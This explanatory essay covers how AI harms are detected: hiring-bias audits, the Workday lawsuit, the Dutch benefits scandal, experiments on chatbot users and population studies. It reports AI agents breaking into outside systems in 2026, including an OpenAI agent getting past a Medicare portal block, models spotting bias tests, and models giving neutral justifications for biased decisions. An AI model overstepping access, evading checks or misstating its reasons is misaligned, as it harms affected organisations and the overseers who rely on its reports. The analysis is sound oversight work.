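The similarity between several of these rates means little because they measure different things. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years. If each ChatGPT user sent twice as many harmless messages, OpenAI's rate per message would fall by half with no change in anyone's health. OpenAI's 0.07% and the Danish 0.07% aren't comparable either, since the first covers a week of use by the general public and the second covers almost three years of care for people who were already ill.

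The differences between the figures also don't show that one of them is wrong. Predicting hospital cases from OpenAI's estimate requires knowing what share of the flags are correct, what share of those users reach a hospital, and in what share of those cases clinicians record that a chatbot was involved. OpenAI's rate implies 700 flagged users per million in a week. If each of the three shares is one in ten, hospitals would record fewer than one of the 700 as a case involving a chatbot. If 90% of the flags are correct and the other two shares are one-half, they would record about 160. Both counts are consistent with OpenAI's estimate.

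The figures also cannot show whether chatbots cause psychosis. To determine this, researchers need to know how common psychosis is among similar people who don't use chatbots, and whether heavy use began before or after the symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which would at least show which came first.

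## Audits and investigations of harms the affected person cannot see

Clinical notes and surveys of acquaintances depend on someone noticing harm to a person. A job applicant whom hiring software unfairly marks down usually can't tell, because she sees neither her score nor the other applications. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that few lawsuits have been filed over such software, and that experts think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use it.

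Derek Mobley, who is suing the American software company Workday, received a job rejection by email at about 1:30 on a weekend morning and concluded from the time that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He would have had less reason to suspect this if the email had arrived during working hours.

The owner of a computer system may also not know that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, has broken in. In both cases, the evidence has to come from someone who deliberately looks for it.

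### How a paired audit works

A paired audit supplies the comparison that the applicant lacks. The auditor submits many pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait and compares the outcomes. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to employers. In one American experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names.

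Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same design to 14 language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs for each model. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

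Only the pairs that received different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and N the total number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / N.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about 698 each way, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 40.

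One split pair proves little, because changing any name may tip a borderline decision. For 95% confidence and 80% power, an auditor needs about

7.9 × (share of pairs that split) / gap²

pairs. With 5.8% of pairs splitting, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 1,100 pairs are enough to detect a gap of two percentage points, but a gap of half a point takes about 18,000.

| Model | Released | Callback gap, white minus Black (percentage points) |
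|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Of the 13 models released since the start of 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their audit included only one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

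### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found larger gaps, gaps in the opposite direction, or none. An earlier study at the University of Washington found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés. That figure is how often one name ranked above another, whereas Gao and colleagues measured how many more applicants got an interview. A model could rank white-associated names first in most comparisons by margins too small to change who is interviewed.

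Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on the details in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in hiring decisions when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing candidates' names did not solve the problem, because models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. The models gave neutral written justifications for the biased decisions, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

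Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains the disagreement. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests containing job applications, loan applications or emergency patients' files that differed only in the name. Each request asked the model to rate a file, give a yes-or-no decision or rank four files together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

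This null result is more informative than most because Vohra and Ravikiran also worked out which effects they could exclude. After adding more rankings of job applicants, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about one-twentieth of a place in a list of four. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for loans or emergency care. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race they measured. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could therefore have mistaken the effect of position for discrimination.

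Models can also often identify this kind of test. When four files were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. Such ties are still poor evidence about real recruitment, where no two files are identical, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications varied too.

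Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both this audit and that of Gao and colleagues, so some of the disagreement may be due to differences between the models tested. An audit that finds no problem applies only to the model version, question and context tested, and an employer who changes any of them needs a new audit.

### What an audit of the model leaves out

In most companies a recruiter sees the software's recommendation and then decides. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied this step with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 jobs with help from a simulated AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), they chose the candidates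 it favoured up to 90% of the time. Human review may therefore remove much less bias than employers expect, although volunteers in an experiment have less at stake than recruiters.

Paired audits also miss a common form of discrimination. Suppose software deducts points for career gaps, and women have more of them. A man and a woman with the same gap would get the same score, so an audit that varied only gender would find nothing, even though the software rejected women more often. American lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a rule applied equally to everyone disadvantages one group. Detecting it requires data on real applicants, who differ in many ways besides gender, so the investigator has to work out which differences explain the result.

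Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to real employers. This method tests more of the hiring process, including the recruiter, but the investigator sees only whether the employer replied and cannot tell whether software or a person caused any difference in replies.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His own record is weak evidence of discrimination. If a fair process gave him a 3% chance of success with each application, he would be rejected all 100 times about 5% of the time. With a 1% chance, this would happen about 37% of the time. The timing of the rejection emails suggests automation, but people could have made the decisions earlier and scheduled the emails.

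In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue, and in May 2025 she provisionally approved a group action over age discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims under California law proceed. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the applicants asked in September to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex.

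According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants' experts report that rejection rates for Black applicants differed from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations, and those for women by more than 15. These figures practically rule out chance, but they don't show how large the differences are. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 94.0% and 94.6% would be about 18 standard deviations apart. With a thousand in each, the rates would have to be about 30% and 70% to be that many standard deviations apart.

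Workday responded on 10 November. It says that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data handed over in the case did not include it. The largest group in the lawsuit alleges age discrimination, which therefore cannot be measured with the available data.

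Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to infer from a rejection that AI was involved. It is much weaker evidence that the features have no effect, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better test would compare how often similar applicants reached an interview with the features on and with them off.

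Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The audits of general-purpose language models can't settle that question, because they tested different software for a different kind of discrimination.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how long such a harm can last when outsiders cannot examine the system. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used software to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with high scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

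Tens of thousands of parents in the Netherlands wrongly lost benefits or had to repay them, and many fell deeply into debt. They knew about the demands, and many complained, but each family saw only its own case, which looked like a dispute about paperwork. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and in July 2020 the data protection authority concluded that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

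About seven years passed before an official body found that nationality played a role in the scores. The tax office could have discovered this with a paired audit, entering the same application twice and changing only the citizenship. The affair does not show how much harm the software did, because officials also investigated whole groups of parents without it, and strict repayment rules turned small errors into large debts.

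### How long the intrusions of 2026 stayed hidden

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the delays were shorter but still lasted months. In the best-documented case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past a block on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

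OpenAI discovered the entry in August, during a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, dates the discovery to 12 August at the latest. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox, so it knew about the entry for at least 29 days of the 84-day delay. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agency in charge read the email on 11 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

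| Developer | When the intrusions happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, also during a test. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, dates that test to May. The affected companies may have learned of these incidents before the public did.

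On 30 June, someone who relied on public reports would have counted none of these intrusions and might have concluded that the spring had passed without any. How much silence should lower belief in an event depends on how long ago the event would have happened. Suppose that a share u of intrusions never becomes public, and that the others surface at a steady rate after an average of D days. If an intrusion happened t days ago, the chance that nobody has yet reported it is

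u + (1 − u) × e^(−t/D).

If there are no false reports, the probability that an intrusion would still be unreported is also the likelihood ratio of the silence. If every intrusion eventually surfaces, with an average delay of 90 days, the ratio is 0.72 after a month, 0.37 after three months and 0.02 after a year. A month of silence is therefore only weak evidence that no intrusion occurred, while a year is strong evidence. But if half of all intrusions never surface, the ratio stays above 0.5 however long the silence lasts.

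Nobody knows u. The average delay is also uncertain, because we know the delays only for intrusions that companies have already disclosed, which leaves out any that take two years to emerge. The Medicare entry might have stayed hidden if a different, much more visible attack had not prompted OpenAI to search its records.

### What outside investigators need

Outsiders find most of the failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Failures that companies find and fix privately rarely enter a public database, so the 5% does not measure the share of all their failures that companies detect.

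*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds documentation and controlled testing, and white-box access includes the model's internal workings and training data. Outside researchers usually have only black-box access, while a company's own staff have white-box access.

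Black-box access is enough for a paired audit of a public chatbot but not for an investigation of hiring software, because an outsider sees the employer's reply but not the score behind it. Someone investigating a claim like Mobley's would need to know which applications the software scored, what scores it gave, which version and settings each employer used, and what the recruiter then decided. They would also need applicants' age, race, sex and disability status, which companies might not collect. In the Medicare case, investigators needed OpenAI's records of what its agent had done. Developers have to keep such records long enough for investigators to use them, since a log deleted after 30 days would have been gone before OpenAI began its review.

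Investigators with the same data can still disagree if they have not settled what counts as unfair. This happened with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

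Both can be right. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another, and that the software flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. If 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend, a flag indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups. But the software has wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend (40%), compared with 80 of the 800 in the second (10%).

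## Controlled experiments on users

An experiment on users changes the software and records how people respond. Researchers can't observe the same person over the same month both with and without a chatbot, so they compare groups of people. In a paired audit, by contrast, they compare the software's responses to two applications that differ in one detail.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, but not for those they haven't, such as a recent divorce.

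If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, divorced people are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are people with any other trait. A later difference between the groups then comes from the chatbot or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance would contribute. With n people in each group and scores that vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

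σ × √(2/n).

With 400 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than 0.14 standard deviations.

Random assignment protects only comparisons between the groups it creates. If participants choose how long to chat or whether to finish the study, comparisons based on those choices have the same weakness as the survey.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States on whether a chatbot that takes the user's side changes how people handle a quarrel.

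In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each, the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, which the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

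| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for these differences. Even the smallest, the half-point drop in willingness to repair a real conflict, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.75 points. The paper describes this drop as a reduction of about 10%, which refers to the average rating and not to the number of people who apologised, since the researchers did not follow participants to find that out.

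All three experiments compared one kind of AI advice with another, and none had a group that received no advice. The difference in people's attitudes could therefore have arisen because the sycophantic chatbot hardened them, because the other chatbot softened them, or both. A developer can choose between the two designs without knowing how much each contributed, but anyone judging whether people would be better off without the chatbot needs that information.

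The averages also do not show how the effect is distributed. A half-point drop could mean that everyone became slightly less willing to apologise, or that one person in ten dropped by five points and the rest did not change. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same research, that anyone can be susceptible, because the effect persisted when they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. This is good evidence that the effect is not confined to one of the groups they measured, but not that it affects everyone.

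Participants preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. In the live chat, they rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Users in OpenAI's A/B test had also seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in the reply's effect when they told participants that a person had written it, and they infer that disclosing AI authorship does not reduce its influence. That null result is weak evidence, because testing whether a label changes an effect takes about four times as many people as testing for an effect of the same size. Judging by the width of the paper's confidence intervals, if the label had changed the effect on how much participants felt they were in the right by 0.3 points, or about a fifth, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-four chance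 of detecting the change.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Loneliness and dependence develop over weeks or months, so an experiment to measure them has to last longer than a single conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

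Participants received a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also assigned each person one of three tasks. Some participants received a personal subject each day, such as their most treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

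Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, found that on average participants became less lonely but also socialised less over the month. Neither change is evidence of an effect, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot to show whether people would have changed anyway.

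The comparisons between the assigned versions are randomised. The companion report describes several differences, including less loneliness and less emotional dependence among people who used either voice than among those who used text. In a revised abstract, however, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The earlier comparisons adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and this adjustment can create a difference that the chatbot did not cause. Suppose the voice version is engaging enough that many kinds of people chat for twenty minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who chatted for twenty minutes, the voice users would be less lonely than the text users, even if neither version affected anyone's loneliness. Adjusting for age does not cause this problem, because the assigned version cannot change a participant's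 age.

The best-known finding is that participants who spent the most time with the chatbot ended the month socialising less, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, whichever version they had. The trial did not assign anyone to heavy use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have withdrawn from friends and talked to ChatGPT every evening, and would appear in the data as a heavy user who had become more isolated. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up came later. The chatbot may have made matters worse for people like her, but the trial cannot show whether it did.

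In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily have negative consequences. The joint summary, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, also says that not all the findings show cause and effect. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by asking half the participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for an hour.

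The trial is also weak evidence of safety. Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, whereas the patient in the San Francisco case report had used ChatGPT all night. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the baseline included any effect that appeared within days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study. If people the chatbot upset were more likely to drop out, the results would understate the harm.

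### Why trials seldom reach rare harms

The OpenAI and MIT trial was large for an experiment of its kind, but 981 people over four weeks add up to 75 years of use. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 10,000 each year, a trial of that size would have a 99% chance of including no cases. Even if a psychiatrist had examined every participant and found no psychosis, the rate could still be as high as 4% a year, by the rule of three.

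If one person in 10,000 develops an illness each year without the chatbot, and using it doubles the risk, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also have to keep the control group away from chatbots for that year, while friends, schools and employers used them.

A larger sample does not help if the people at risk are not in it. Suppose 1% of users have a history of psychosis, and a chatbot harms one in 100 of them and nobody else. The rate of harm among all users is one in 10,000. If researchers screen out these people, the rate in their trial is zero, however many others they enrol. Excluding vulnerable people is usually right, because researchers should not knowingly give a sycophantic chatbot to someone who is becoming delusional. But the more strongly researchers suspect serious harm,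 the harder it is to justify an experiment that would confirm it.

Consent also affects who takes part. OpenAI's companion report states that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, especially one that looks for negative effects. People who agree to four weeks of questionnaires about their feelings may be more stable than those who would not. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so their results provide little evidence about how the same advice affects someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or cut off a parent.

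Most trials therefore rely on surrogate outcomes, such as a loneliness score or a stated willingness to apologise. What a surrogate implies about the harm itself depends on two further quantities:

effect on harm = (effect on surrogate × effect of surrogate on harm) + effect by other routes.

Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.1 points on a questionnaire, and each point of loneliness adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of depression. Researchers who use loneliness as a surrogate for depression would predict that the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points. But if people who confide in the chatbot also put off seeing a doctor, and this adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, the net effect is a rise of 0.3 percentage points. The researchers would have measured loneliness accurately but wrongly concluded that the chatbot reduces depression.

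Participants in the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial felt less lonely but saw less of other people, so the two main surrogate outcomes pointed in opposite directions. The effect on their health depends on which change matters more over several years, and the trial was too short to measure that.

### A trial that could not settle its question

Developers worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. An attack with such a virus would be extremely rare, and staging one would be unethical, so researchers measure whether models help novices with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind.

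Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with objectives but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual safety classifiers. Staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

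The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

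So few people succeeded that the trial had little power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. They calculate that, at the success rate observed without the models, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. A reader who gave a doubling a 50% chance beforehand would lower her estimate to about 40% if she knew only that the result was not significant, and to roughly 30% if she also knew the counts, in which the group with the models did slightly worse.

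After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks in the trial, including easier ones that many participants completed. It estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match that of the main result, but the two intervals come from different analyses.)

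| Possible effect on the chance of success | Main result, three core tasks | Later estimate, a typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Models halve it | Open | Excluded |
| No effect | Open | Open |
| 1.4 times | Open | Open, and close to the best estimate |
| 2.15 times, the effect the trial was planned to detect | Open | Open |
| 3 times | Excluded | Excluded |

The trial therefore did not rule out the effect that its designers had considered plausible. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That describes the results in their laboratory, but neither interval rules out a doubling, which many people would call substantial. The trial does count against claims that these models made novices several times as likely to succeed.

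Other results lean towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with the models. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a few people who started well could put their group ahead at many steps.

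Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues read this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But participants chose how much to use the models, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Those who were struggling may have asked the most questions, which would hide a real benefit.

A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and about 1,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. It would also need to use newer models. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and for most of it participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The upper limit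 of 2.62 applies only to the models tested, and a 2026 model could give more help.

### Staggered roll-outs

Companies often release a new version to some users before others. If they chose the order at random, every gradual release would be an experiment on a scale that no university could afford. Analysts would compare how an outcome changed in the two groups while only one had the new version:

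effect = (change in the early group) − (change in the late group).

Suppose a company gives a new model to 10 million users eight weeks before another 10 million. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% a week, software would flag about 7,000 people in each group each week for possible psychosis or mania. One week of data would be enough to detect a rise or fall of about 5% in the share of users flagged. Detecting a change in psychosis itself would take longer. If one user in 10,000 develops psychosis each year, each group would have about 150 cases over the eight weeks, enough to detect an increase of about a third. But if only a tenth of those cases could be linked to users through health records, the risk would have to more than double to be detected with confidence.

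Randomly choosing which users get a new version first is easier to justify ethically than most experiments, because everyone will receive that version anyway. Users may still reasonably object to a company studying their mental health without asking, and linking their accounts to medical records would require permission. The company also has to measure the right outcome, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

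A staged roll-out compares users who have the new version with users who still have the old one, so it cannot detect a harm that both versions cause equally. The comparison ends when the remaining users get the update, so it also cannot detect harms that take longer than the delay to develop.

### Withdrawal experiments

Researchers can also recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly ask half of them to stop or cut down. This design reaches people with years of exposure, and it is easier to justify than giving a suspected cause of harm to people who have avoided it. If the group asked to stop or cut down then sleeps more and sees friends more often than the other group, chatbot use had probably been reducing both.

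Many participants will not do as they are asked. Comparing those who stopped with those who didn't would reintroduce self-selection, so researchers compare everyone asked to stop with everyone else, then adjust for the difference in how many stopped. If 60% of the first group stop and 10% of the second stop without being asked, the request changed the behaviour of half the first group. An average improvement of 0.05 points across that whole group then implies an improvement of about 0.1 points among those who stopped because of the request, provided that the request affected people only by getting them to stop.

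If participants feel worse after an experiment takes away their chatbot, the result is hard to interpret. People may grieve for a chatbot even if it was harming them, and a two-week experiment might measure little besides that grief. Participants may also switch to a competing chatbot. The experiment can also miss harms that don't reverse. If a user has already left her job on a chatbot's advice, taking the chatbot away will not restore her salary, so the experiment will show no effect on it.

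### Simulated users

Some harms are too dangerous to test on people, so developers can have a second language model play the user. They might instruct it to behave like a man who has slept three hours a night for a week and believes he has a mission, then let it talk to each of two versions of a chatbot for 200 messages. They can repeat this thousands of times.

A test with a simulated user can show what each version of the chatbot writes during a long conversation, which one-reply benchmarks cannot. But it doesn't show what would happen to a real person, such as whether he would lose sleep or stop taking medication. If the simulated user becomes more convinced of his mission after the chatbot agrees with him, that is only a prediction of how such a person would write, based on the training and instructions of the model playing him. The simulated user may also be too cooperative, or explain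 his beliefs more clearly than a manic patient would, which would make the conversation easier for the chatbot than a real one.

Running more simulations does not correct this. The expected squared error of an estimate from n simulated conversations is

(error in the simulation)² + σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation between conversations. Going from a thousand conversations to a million reduces the second term almost to nothing and leaves the first unchanged. The result would have a very narrow confidence interval, possibly around the wrong value.

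Developers can check a simulation against experiments on real people. For example, they could repeat Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment with simulated participants and see whether sycophancy lowers their willingness to repair a conflict by about half a point. A drop of three points, or no drop, would show that the simulation is a poor guide even to ordinary quarrels. A match would justify some trust in the simulation for similar quarrels, but much less for psychosis, where researchers have no randomised result to compare it with.

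## Population studies of small effects spread over many people

An experiment needs thousands of volunteers to detect three minutes of lost sleep, and some of the harms people fear from AI may be even smaller. Researchers look for them in payrolls, hospital statistics and national surveys, which cover enough people to reveal small changes. But nobody randomly assigned the people in these records to use AI, so it is usually harder to determine what caused a change than to detect it.

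### Why a small shift can matter

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that many people at a small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had an affected baby in only 0.7 of every 1,000 births, but they had so many babies that they accounted for 51% of cases. Mothers aged 40 and over, whose risk was at least 18 times as high, accounted for 13%.

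A slight shift across a whole population can also cause many serious cases. If a measure of distress follows a bell curve, and anyone more than three standard deviations above the average counts as seriously ill, then 135 people in 100,000 are seriously ill. A chatbot that raised everyone's distress by 0.02 standard deviations would increase that number to 144. Among a billion users, the nine extra cases per 100,000 would come to about 90,000 people. That is more than the 50,000 cases caused by a chatbot that made one in ten of 500,000 especially vulnerable users seriously ill.

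For a shift of d standard deviations, a randomised trial with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate needs about

15.7 / d²

people in each group. With d = 0.02, that is about 39,000 people per group. If the researchers counted serious illnesses instead of average distress, they would need about 2.6 million per group. Without a trial of that size, they can only extrapolate from larger effects.

The number of cases also depends on which users shift. If 2% of users shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest did not shift, the average shift would still be 0.02, but there would be about 43 extra cases per 100,000 instead of nine. If the people closest to the threshold were unaffected, there might be no extra cases.

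### Harms that nobody notices

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an effect too small to feel can still be a harm, though some people doubt this. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but after all thousand have pressed, the victims are in agony.

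Parfit thought the torturers were plainly acting wrongly and offered two possible reasons. Pain may worsen without the sufferer noticing, in which case each torturer does a tiny harm to a thousand people. Alternatively, an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), replied that the steps in such a case cannot all be imperceptible. If a thousand presses take a victim from comfort to agony, at least one of them must change what she would say if asked how she felt. Each torturer therefore risks causing noticeable harm, and that risk is enough to make pressing the button wrong.

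The disagreement affects what a critic of the video app has to show. On Kagan's view, three lost minutes matter because they will push some users over a threshold, such as the point at which they fall asleep at the wheel, so the critic needs evidence that such thresholds exist. On Parfit's view, causing each of 100 million people a slight loss could be wrong even if nobody had an accident.

### What makes population studies hard to interpret

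Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases but could not explain why one smoker fell ill and another did not. His real example was Scotland, where everyone's water is soft. Studies within Scotland found no relation between soft water and deaths from heart disease, but studies across the whole United Kingdom, where water hardness varies, found a clear one.

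Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would miss effects that reach both groups. For example, a job applicant who writes her own letters still competes with applicants who send out hundreds of generated ones. The problem would be worst for gradual disempowerment, a predicted slow loss of human influence over institutions, because everyone would live under the same institutions.

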